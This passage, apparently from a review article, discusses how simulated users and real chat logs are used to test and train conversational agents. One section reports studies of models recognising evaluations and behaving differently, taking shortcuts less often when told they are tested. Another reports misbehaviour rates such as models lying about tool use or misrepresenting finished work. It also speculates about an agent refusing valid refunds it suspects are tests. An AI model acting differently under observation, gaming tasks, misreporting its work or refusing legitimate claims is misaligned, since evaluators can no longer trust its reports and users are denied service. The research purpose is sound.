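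The calibration result is less certain. With the standard prompt, the same simulator had a calibration error of 10.2 points on all 165 tasks but 18 on these 50, which suggests that the smaller test adds a lot of noise. With ten tasks in each of five difficulty groups, chance alone would produce an error of around 15 points even if the simulator behaved exactly like people. The researchers call this a small initial experiment and don't claim that prompting can never work. The experiment does show that correcting a simulator's known faults one by one can make it less like people overall.

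The agent also had low success rates with the four specially trained simulators in the same study, including UserLM-8B. The researchers' explanation is that these simulators followed instructions poorly, and their low index scores fit that explanation. If a simulated customer forgets which item to return, even a perfect agent will fail. A developer might misread the low success rates as a sign that these simulators were more demanding, like real customers.

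Zhu and colleagues also gave randomly chosen WildChat profiles to simulated τ-bench customers. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, and six different models played the customers. On average, the profiles lowered the agent's success rate by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The researchers call this a realistic stress test, but the conversations they describe include both realistic customer behaviour and simulator errors. In one, a customer with an aggressive style wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS" when the task was to ask for compensation, and the agent took it as a request to cancel. Real customers do write like that, and an agent should cope with it. In another, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A customer with a hesitant style agreed to cancel at the first attempt, so the task failed because the simulator had abandoned its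 instructions.

The average drops are also uncertain. Across the six models, the effect of the profiles ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5, and each average is little more than one standard error from zero. The largest loss was on retail tasks with gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers say ignores the profile instructions entirely. Without this model, the average drop is 5.3 points on airline tasks but only 1.1 on retail tasks.

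Moods in the original τ-bench instructions, such as Mei Davis's sadness about her debts, can make a test artificially harder. When the instructions said "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just said it was really upset. With such directions, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters instead of 514. The same instructions can therefore produce very different tests depending on which model plays the customer.

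Removing the moods raised the average success rate on retail tasks from 61.4 to 68.4 percent and left the airline average almost unchanged. Theatrical behaviour can't explain all of the retail gain, because the largest increase, nearly 17 points, occurred with GPT-4o, which had hardly reacted to the moods. The researchers used a language model to separate the moods from the tasks, and it may also have made some tasks easier.

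### Why reading transcripts can mislead

Chen, Crook and Roller (2021) found in *Teaching Models new APIs* that judging a simulator by whether its conversations look right can fail badly. They trained four kinds of neural network to play both user and assistant. The simulated user received an API call as its goal, and a conversation succeeded if the assistant, which could not see the goal, eventually made the same call.

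The weakest network, an older type called an LSTM, succeeded on 4.2 percent of goals, an improved LSTM on 30.2 percent, and the best network, BART, on 58.3 percent. The researchers then showed people pairs of conversations and asked which assistant they would rather use. People chose the weakest network over the improved LSTM 52 percent of the time and over BART about 40 percent of the time.

The weakest network had learned a few plausible conversations and repeated them almost regardless of the goal, usually ending with an announcement that the task was complete. The human judges saw the messages but not the goals or the API calls, so they could not tell, for example, whether a smooth conversation had booked a table for the night the customer wanted.

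Newer models follow their goals much better, but automatic judges can also miss departures from the goal. None of the five comparisons in the RealUserSim test measures whether the simulated user stuck to the goal, so a simulator could imitate a person's style perfectly while asking for the wrong thing. *UXBench Pro* (2026) has simulators continue 150 real conversations from partway through and compares their messages with what the real users wrote. It separately scores the feedback users give, the content of their messages and their style, because similar wording does not guarantee similar behaviour.

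Researchers can also test whether a simulated user responds to an agent's quality. Google Research's *ConvApparel* contains conversations that people had with two agents, one good and one bad. The researchers train a simulator only on conversations with the good agent, then connect it to the bad one. If it has learned how people react, and not just how satisfied customers write, its simulated frustration should rise and its simulated satisfaction fall about as much as people's did.

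This test measures both resemblance and prediction, because the simulator has to respond to an agent it has never encountered the way people did. It is a fairly easy test of ranking, because the two agents were designed to differ in quality.

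## What real chat logs and recruited testers can establish

Part of a gap between simulated and human results can come from the human conversations. In the experiments so far, researchers mostly judged simulators against conversations with people, but they had recruited most of those people and told them what to ask for. Logs of real customers also have flaws as tests.

### Recruited callers and real ones

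Let's Go, the telephone service for Pittsburgh bus times, answered calls from the public at night, so researchers could compare recruited and real callers on the same system. For *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (2007), Ai, Raux and colleagues brought 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh into a laboratory and gave each three trips to ask about. The system completed 80.7 percent of the 102 recruited calls they analysed and 67 percent of 200 calls from the public.

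A call counted as complete if the system collected enough information to search the timetable and then gave a result, so a search for the wrong stop would still count. The difference of nearly 14 points is more than twice its standard error, which is about 5 points if the calls are independent. One of the three laboratory trips required a change of buses, which the system did not explicitly handle, so the laboratory tasks weren't simply easier.

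Recruited callers used more words per turn and took more turns per call. Real callers interrupted more, pressed telephone keys more and asked for help more often. Most real callers opened with a bus number, while recruited callers often opened with a departure point, perhaps because their instructions gave a starting point, a destination and a time. Ai and colleagues suggest that the recruited callers were more patient, and that some real callers may have been on the street, worried about missing a bus.

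A later competition on the same bus service tested systems with both recruited callers and the public, so the two rankings can be compared. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues (2011) first had recruited callers, mostly dialogue researchers, phone four systems about assigned trips. They then opened the three most stable systems to the public for 14 days each and checked by hand whether each caller got correct information.

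| System | Success with recruited callers (%) | Success with the public (%) | Words misrecognised, recruited callers (%) | Words misrecognised, the public (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS3 | 89.4 | 64.6 | 27.9 | 42.5 |
| SYS4 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 27.5 | 35.7 |
| SYS1 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

SYS3 led SYS4 by 14.8 points with recruited callers but trailed it by 7.3 points with the public. Each difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain either. SYS1 came last with both groups, but its 4.3-point gap behind SYS3 with the public could be due to chance.

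Black and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to speech recognition. SYS4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made real callers' answers easier to recognise. Dialogue researchers may speak to a machine much the same way however it words its questions, so SYS4's design gave it less of an advantage with them.

The recruited calls also did not reveal one of SYS3's worst faults. The published rates imply that SYS3 wrongly told about 18 percent of real callers that it had no bus for them, but it made this mistake with none of the recruited callers.

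A transport company that tested only with recruited callers would therefore have chosen SYS3. This reversal is less likely in text chat, which involves no speech recognition. But the recruited customers in the τ-bench studies also worked from instructions, and none of them lost money if a refund failed.

Recruited testers have one clear advantage, which is that researchers know what each of them was supposed to ask for. With real callers, someone has to infer what they wanted from what they said.

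### Why a log is an awkward test

Logs of real customers contain genuine goals, but they record only one reply at each point, and another might have been better. Black and colleagues give the example of a caller who asks if there is a bus from the current location to the airport. "No" may be strictly correct, but a more useful reply would add that a direct bus leaves from a stop two blocks away. If the log contains the plain "no", a test that checks whether replies match the log will mark the more useful one wrong.

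The logged reply may also be a mistake. When SYS3 told members of the public that it had no bus for them, it was wrong about 60 percent of the time. A new system scored against those replies would lose points whenever it found a bus that SYS3 had missed. Human staff also make mistakes that end up in the logs, as when a hotel clerk quotes last season's breakfast hours.

The recorded user cannot react to a different reply. In one call to Let's Go, the system asks when the caller wants to travel, and the caller starts to say nine, then changes it to seven p.m. If a new system asks for the bus number instead, the next line of the log is still a time of day. The tester must either stop there or continue a conversation that no longer makes sense.

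Anonymisation can remove facts that the task depends on. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and credit card numbers before releasing their collection, which supplied RealUserSim's user profiles. This does little harm to a request for help with an essay. But suppose a customer writes, "Please move [name]'s booking and text me on [number]." No system can make the right API call from that message. A sensible reply would ask for the name, but it would not match the log, where the clerk could see the name and moved the booking.

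Logs may omit customers who gave up, or record them in a form that is hard to score. Black and colleagues left out calls in which the caller never spoke, because the caller hung up or the line failed. They excluded 45 such calls for SYS1, 21 for SYS3 and 72 for SYS4. Counting these calls as failures would cut SYS4's lead over SYS3 from 7.3 points to 3.3, which is small enough to be due to chance.

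The researchers scored a call as a failure if it ended before the system gave any information, although some callers may have hung up because their bus had arrived. Excluding those calls would leave SYS4 ahead by 5.7 points. Researchers could not make either calculation from a log that keeps only completed conversations.

Logs also go out of date. Pittsburgh's transport authority changed its timetables about every three months and had cancelled some routes just before the competition. An answer that was correct in spring could send a caller to a bus that no longer ran in July, so the organisers wanted all the live calls to fall under a single timetable.

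### Using logs despite their faults

The simplest way to use a log is to choose among candidate replies, as in the concierge experiment, but this method has nearly all these faults. Accepting any of the top ten candidates helps with only one of them, that several replies may be good.

Another method is to keep a logged conversation up to some point, have a new system write the next reply, and ask a person or a language model to judge it. The judge doesn't need the logged reply, so it no longer matters if the clerk's reply was wrong or phrased differently. The conversation stops there, so the recorded user doesn't have to react to the new reply. The method still can't restore names or customers missing from the logs, and it tests one reply instead of the whole task.

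Researchers can also keep only the users' requests and build a new test from them. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from a public website and turned 200 of the hardest and best-written requests into a benchmark. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo to score how well a request would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. *WildBench* (2024) also selected real users' requests for difficulty and variety, then had them reviewed by hand. *WildChat* had set aside 14,743 conversations for this benchmark.

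Tests such as *WildBench* contain real requests, but not in their real proportions. A request for a simple recipe may be common, but it gets left out if it doesn't help distinguish between two good models. A *WildBench* score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model satisfies the people who supplied the requests.

### Who is in the public logs

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the two best-known public collections of chat logs. Both come from free websites where people could chat without an account if they agreed to have their conversations released.

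| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Offer to users | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Free use of 25 models, with anonymous contests between them |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| Most common use | Help with writing | Coding and software |

The websites attracted different people and produced different conversations. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, shows a cluster of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. If two models are equally good overall but one writes better and the other codes better, which one scores higher would probably depend on the collection.

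What the LMSYS website offered also affected how people used it. Users could compare two models side by side, and the researchers kept up interest by publishing leaderboards. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. It also finds that adversarial and explicit requests tend to come early. People testing chatbots in this way are real users, but they are not much like customers who need help with a missing parcel.

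Zheng and colleagues found groups of nearly identical requests that scripts may have submitted in bulk, and they warn that the topics in their data might not reflect real use. About 49 percent of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, which belongs to the model family the website offered by default. A later, larger release of WildChat contains huge spikes in daily traffic, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024.

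Cleaning the data also involves choices. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from 478,498 English conversations in WildChat and drops those that the model refused at once, along with those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Most of the immediate refusals came from invalid input, so dropping them is reasonable for a study of ordinary conversations. But a test built from the remainder would miss users whose legitimate requests the model refused at once.

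The two collections can show how people phrase requests to a chatbot. They contain little evidence about how people behave when an agent makes mistakes with their booking over several turns, because neither is a log of customer service and about 59 percent of WildChat conversations are a single request and reply.

### Tests that models recognise

Since about 2025, developers have had another reason to prefer real conversations. Current models can often tell a constructed test from real use, and some behave differently when they detect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that test results could therefore fail to predict how a model behaves after release. It distinguishes models that mention, unprompted, that they are being tested from models that can identify a test when asked.

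Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models recognise tests when prompted. They gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked several questions about each to score how test-like it seemed. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

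One of the questions asks whether the conversation has spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone, which simulated customers often lack. It was among the most useful questions for four of six models. A simulated customer's politeness could therefore be a clue that the conversation isn't real, although the study did not test any simulated customers.

These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because the researchers asked directly. That rate seems to be rising, however. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months.

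A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

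A model can also look worse than it is when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied had lower success rates in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was right. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

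A customer service agent could make a similar error. If it treats a simulated customer's unusual refund request as a test of fraud prevention, it may refuse a valid claim that it would have paid in real use. This is a guess, because the evidence comes mainly from safety tests rather than from bookings or returns.

Developers usually publish more about how often models recognise tests than about how this affects the results. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

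### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI responded by building tests from real conversations. Its researchers described an early version in December 2025 and a larger study in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The method has five steps.

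1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour.
4. Use fixed instructions to a language-model judge to measure how often each kind occurs, and record this as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model and compare.

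When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled replayed ones as tests about as often as real ones (5.12 percent and 5.38 percent). In each of six groups of ordinary tests, including programming and mathematics problems, it labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent as tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made many of these recognisable. Some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were informally testing it or asking for help with schoolwork.

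This comparison was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas a forecast for a new model uses conversations in which an older model wrote the previous replies. Li and colleagues found that which model originally wrote the replies still affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they regenerated as many as nine of its last messages. Neither study makes clear whether a new model would therefore notice a replay more often.

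Other developers have begun making similar comparisons. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in most safety tests the Beam model mentions being tested about as often as it does in real use. The exception is tests in which a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules, where some suspicion may be useful.

Replay's forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. The researchers could compare them with their usual tests, which consist of real requests that had caused trouble before. In 13 of the cases they could compare, the real frequency of a kind of bad behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of these, and the usual tests did in 7.

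Predicting the actual rates was harder. The researchers measured error as

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁),

where r₁ is the forecast and r₂ the real rate, so being twice too high and twice too low both count as 2. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of bad reply are much more common than others in every release, so a forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too.

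For GPT-5.4, forecasting no change worked about as well as replay. Replay came closer to the real rate for 11 of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, but its average score was no better. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer for 8 of 11 kinds. The method therefore provides stronger evidence that gains transfer than that levels do, at least for the frequency of bad replies.

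The largest error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2. If its replies in its own conversations differ from those in real use, the difference is caused by the test software, since the model and the conversations are the same. If the two sets of replies differ from each other, the difference is caused by the older conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the software. With a perfect copy of the real set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. A realistic customer is evidently not enough if the system under test runs in unrealistic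 conditions.

A more basic limit for systems that complete tasks is that replay regenerates only one reply. It can estimate how often an agent invents a refund policy, but not how many customers eventually get their refund. In the researchers' early attempts, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But they were forecasting how often bad replies occur, and a success rate depends on the whole conversation.

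Replaying conversations is also difficult when the agent uses tools, because a replayed customer request could trigger a second, real refund. Williams and colleagues tried having a language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a programming agent. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, almost exactly chance, once the tool simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only services.

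Even a very large replay can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who did not let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts may not apply to them.

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations, so the company tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could replace them. Using WildChat raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would behave better were correct in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

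*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this test to five OpenAI models and ranked them on each of 18 kinds of bad behaviour. The rankings based on WildChat had an average Spearman correlation of 0.57 with those based on real use. This is a moderately good result, given that the WildChat conversations are two to three years old and 3 percent of them consist of a single greeting.

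Errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large on six kinds of failure connected with tools and longer tasks as on the rest. These six included lying about using a tool and misrepresenting what work the model had finished. An agent that looks up orders and changes bookings can fail in these ways, but no public log on the scale of WildChat records real customers using one.

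## When training on simulated conversations helps real users

Developers also train systems on simulated conversations. This relies on gain transfer, because what the system learns from simulated customers has to help real ones. Such gains can disappear. For example, entity-type features solved the phone-number task in the simulated restaurant bookings but made no difference on the telephone calls.

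### How a system learns its simulator's habits

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions over many conversations, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards those that led to higher rewards. The resulting rule for choosing the next action is called a policy.

Suppose a booking needs four details, a correct booking adds 20 points, and each system turn subtracts one. The system can ask for the details in four turns and stop there, or use four more to confirm them ("Six people, is that right?"). If it never mishears its simulated user, it scores 20 − 8 = 12 points with confirmation and 20 − 4 = 16 without, so training will produce a policy that never confirms anything.

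With real callers, the system mishears some share m of the details. If it asks again after each error it discovers, and always understands "yes" and "no", the expected rewards are

never confirming: 20(1 − m)⁴ − 4

always confirming: 20 − 8/(1 − m).

When the system mishears one detail in ten, never confirming, the policy that was perfect in simulation, gets only 66 percent of bookings right. It earns 9.1 points, while always confirming earns 11.1. Confirming is better whenever the system mishears more than about 6 percent of details.

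Training is more vulnerable to a simulator's faults than testing is. A simulated score is the score the system would get with real people plus some overstatement. A test measures the simulated score of one system, while training searches many policies for the one with the highest simulated score. It will find policies that exploit the simulator's faults as readily as policies that help people, which is called overfitting to the simulator.

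But a policy that confirms less can still do better with real users. In *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* (2006), Lemon, Georgila and Henderson tested a policy learned from recorded flight bookings and adapted to tourist information. In simulation, it had beaten the best existing flight-booking system by 37 percent. Eighteen people then held 180 conversations, some with this policy and some with a hand-written one. The learned policy confirmed less often, but people considered 81.8 percent of its tasks complete, compared with 67.6 percent for the hand-written policy, and its conversations were about three system turns shorter. People did not like it any better. The database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so the system could skip a question and show everything that matched, which would work badly in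 a real city.

### Testing a policy on a different simulator

Testing a policy with a different simulated user may reveal that it has overfitted to the one it was trained with. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) trained flight-booking policies with three simulators based on the same 697 recorded conversations. The simplest, a bigram model, chose the user's reply from the system's last action alone. The Levin model allowed only sensible pairs of action and reply, and the Pietquin model also kept track of the user's goal.

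The researchers gave the system 25 points for each of four details it obtained and 25 more for each one it confirmed, and subtracted one point for each action it took. The policy trained with the bigram simulator scored 129.9 when tested on that simulator, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system in the recorded conversations, but only 62.9 when tested on the Pietquin simulator. Policies trained with the two better simulators still did well when tested on the bigram one.

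The policy trained with the bigram simulator had learned to repeat a detail without asking anything, as in "Flying to London." In the recordings, users often replied to turns that included a repetition like this, usually because the turn also included a question. The bigram simulator therefore replied even when there was only the repetition. The better simulators usually stayed silent, as people would, so the policy wasted many turns waiting for a confirmation.

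Testing on another simulator can't reveal a fault that both simulators share. All three policies opened by asking for all four details. On average, they requested over 90 percent of the missing details in each turn, while the hand-written systems requested between 24 and 43 percent. None of the simulated users behaved as if overwhelmed. Schatzmann and colleagues expected that real callers would be harder to understand and more likely to hang up, but they did not test the policies on people.

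They did look for support in the recordings. If a policy is good, recorded conversations should score higher when the system happened to act as the policy would have. The correlation between this agreement and the score was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. The order is plausible, but the correlations are weak, and a system may also act more sensibly because a conversation is already going well.

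*Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation* (Lemon and Liu, 2007) varied the conditions rather than the type of simulator. The system had to obtain three details from a cooperative or an uncooperative simulated user, with low or high speech-recognition noise. Its reward was the percentage chance that the results included what the user wanted, minus five points per turn.

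| Trained with | Tested: cooperative, low noise | Cooperative, high noise | Uncooperative, low noise | Uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.7 | 49.6 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 74.7 | 50.1 | 27.8 | 14.4 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 54.9 | 21.1 | 37.6 | 8.9 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 54.5 | 25.4 | 39.4 | 10.2 |

Training with high noise beat training with low noise in seven of eight comparisons, even when the test had low noise, though never by more than 4.4 points. This is slightly puzzling, because no policy should beat one fully optimised for the test conditions. The low-noise training probably did not reach the best policy.

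In Lemon and Liu's table, policies trained on uncooperative users scored 19 to 29 points lower with cooperative users than policies trained on cooperative users at the same noise level. This contradicts the paper's text, where they also claim that policies trained on uncooperative users do well with cooperative ones. The uncooperative user picked its acts at random and was as likely to say nothing as to answer, so a system trained with it had little chance to learn what to do with a helpful answer.

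### Early systems that people tried

Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008), in *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, trained a tourist-information system on about 100,000 conversations with an agenda-based simulator. They started without noise and added it in stages. The system kept several possible interpretations of what the user had said, each with a probability, instead of keeping only the most likely one. Thirty-six people then tested trained and hand-written policies while artificial noise played in their headphones.

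Training raised the share of fully completed tasks from 63.9 to 78.7 percent, a gain of more than two standard errors. In an older system that kept only one interpretation, the trained policy completed 65.7 percent, compared with 64.8 for the hand-written one. Training seems to help only if the system can use what the policy has learned. In simulation, the policy trained with rising noise also succeeded more often at high error rates than one trained without noise. People never tried the policy trained without noise, so the study can't show how much the noise contributed to the gain.

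In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) worked on a music player for cars, which has to decide when to stop asking questions and how to present the songs it has found. They had no working system to record, so six people secretly played the part of the system for 21 drivers in a driving simulator. The researchers used these sessions to build the simulated user, a model of the noise, and a reward based on the drivers' ratings.

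The resulting policy earned about 50 times as much reward in simulation as one that copied the average human operator, and almost 18 times as much with real users. The gain carried over, but it was much smaller than in simulation. Ratios like these can be very large just because the comparison policy earned almost nothing, so the users' ratings, which were 10 percent higher on average, give a better idea of the improvement.

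### The best-looking simulator did not train the best system

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) built six simulators for restaurant bookings and trained one system with each. Three simulators chose the user's next act with an agenda and hand-written rules, and three learned from MultiWOZ conversations how to choose it. To put the act into words, some simulators used templates, some retrieved sentences that people had written, and some generated new ones.

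Ten volunteers read conversations by each simulator and rated its overall quality. Then 100 crowd workers used each trained system to pursue a goal and reported whether it had solved their problem. The solved ratio counts "yes" as 1, "partially" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The last column is a new calculation from the published results.

| Simulator used in training | Rating of simulator (out of 5) | Solved ratio with people (%) | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Success with own simulator (%) | Average success with the other five (%) |
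|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 81.4 | 4.29 | 98.3 | 78.9 |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 3.74 | 90.6 | 4.52 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 3.36 | 90.4 | 4.38 | 98.0 | 86.8 |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 78.1 | 3.87 | 97.8 | 54.1 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 4.01 | 82.3 | 4.23 | 96.5 | 50.0 |
| Learned, one network for everything | 2.64 | 60.7 | 3.42 | 79.8 | 39.9 |

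Volunteers gave their highest rating to the simulator that combined learned dialogue acts with human-written templates, but the system trained with it was the second worst. The best system was trained with the simulator that ranked fourth. The volunteers evidently valued the fluent, coherent conversations that templates provide, but fluency did little to prepare a system for real users.

A system's success with its own simulator barely predicted its solved ratio, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07. Its average success with the other five simulators was a much better predictor, with a tau of 0.73. Six systems are too few for a precise estimate, but testing on several unfamiliar simulators was clearly more informative than testing on the familiar one.

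It still gave a poor idea of the size of the differences. The three systems trained with learned simulators succeeded in at most 36 percent of conversations with any agenda-based simulator, yet people rated about 80 percent of their conversations with each of the better two as solved.

Shi and colleagues give two explanations for the results. One is that the learned simulators stuck to the most common paths through a conversation. For example, they rarely asked whether the system had anything else to suggest, while the agenda simulator had an explicit rule for this. The other is that retrieved sentences exposed the system to more varied language. The evidence for the second explanation is mixed, because the agenda simulator with generated sentences used the smallest vocabulary of the six simulators and trained a system that was just as good.

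A study by Amazon researchers also suggests that varying the course of the conversation helps. Lin, Auvray and colleagues (2020), in *Dialog Simulation with Realistic Variations for Training Goal-Oriented Conversational Systems*, started from a few annotated conversations about booking tickets. A baseline program changed only the wording and details such as film titles, while their simulator also let simulated users correct themselves, change their minds and pursue goals in different orders.

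The researchers trained models on 10,000 conversations of each kind and tested them on 50 conversations in which a hidden person had played the system. Relative to the baseline, the additional variation improved the models' recognition of names and times by 17 to 19 percent and their accuracy in choosing the next action together with all its details by 49 to 53 percent. Most of the improvement came from new conversations about goals in the original examples, and adding new combinations of goals helped only slightly. With the baseline program, the models stopped improving after about 1,000 conversations because further conversations repeated the same few patterns. The tests used fixed transcripts, so they don't measure how many people would have got their tickets.

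### Language-model assistants tested with people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to work with users over several turns. Most training rewards the immediate reply, which discourages a model from asking a question when it could produce an answer. *CollabLLM* instead has GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation after each possible reply. The reward for the reply is the average score of these continuations, where the score is

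task success + interactivity − min(λ × length, 1).

A language model judges interactivity, and λ sets the penalty for text that the user has to read and write. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model's program also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not want. The trained model first asks about such choices, and its program passes all the tests.

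*CollabLLM* raised task performance by an average of 18.5 percent in simulation. The researchers then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. *CollabLLM* increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent compared with the original model. It also saved time compared with the original model when that model was instructed to ask questions, so the gain did not come simply from asking more questions.

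This is good evidence that the complete method helps people with writing, but it doesn't show how much the simulated users contributed. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of some training conversations, and the small model may have improved partly by imitating it. On a separate set of questions, a version trained on programming tasks asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, but its accuracy on the clear ones fell from 90 to 72 percent because it more often asked when it should have answered.

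In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with the same reward and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat. In a human study, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

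| Assistant | Judges' score with role-playing user | Judges' score with a new WildChat-trained user | Wins against untrained assistant, WildBench (%) | Wins against untrained assistant, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Trained with WildChat-trained user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 58.1 |

Training with the role-playing simulated user raised the assistant's score in simulation by 20 points but made no detectable difference with real users. Training with the more realistic simulated user produced a modest but real gain. The resulting assistant won 58.1 percent of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95 percent interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 percent of comparisons with the assistant trained on the role-playing user.

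The new WildChat-trained simulator, which was not used to train either assistant, ranked the two assistants correctly. But it also showed a 12-point gain for the role-play-trained assistant that people did not notice. The two language-model judges that scored this test had also set the reward in training, so the assistant may have learned to write responses that those judges score highly. A developer who wants to know whether training worked at all should change the judges as well as the simulated user.

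The two studies seem to disagree, because *CollabLLM* also trained with a role-playing user and people preferred the result. However, its reward compared the outcome with a reference answer, its simulated user was instructed to be vague and make typing errors, and its base model was larger. No experiment has yet tested the effects of these differences separately.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) improved a model's results with people without training it on any human conversations. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and trained the model to ask a simulated user about the missing details. The simulated user answered only what the model asked. The reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in the model's final description.

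In simulation, the model recovered 78.2 percent of the details, up from 27.7 percent before training. When it wasn't allowed to ask anything, training made almost no difference, so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. In a study, 76 people each saw a picture and tried to get an image generator to reproduce it. With the trained model, the images were significantly closer to the originals, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time.

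The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering. It did no better than the ordinary version even when the test users were impatient, recovering 65.9 percent of details compared with 69.1 percent, so they tested only the ordinary version with people.

### Results that stop at another simulator

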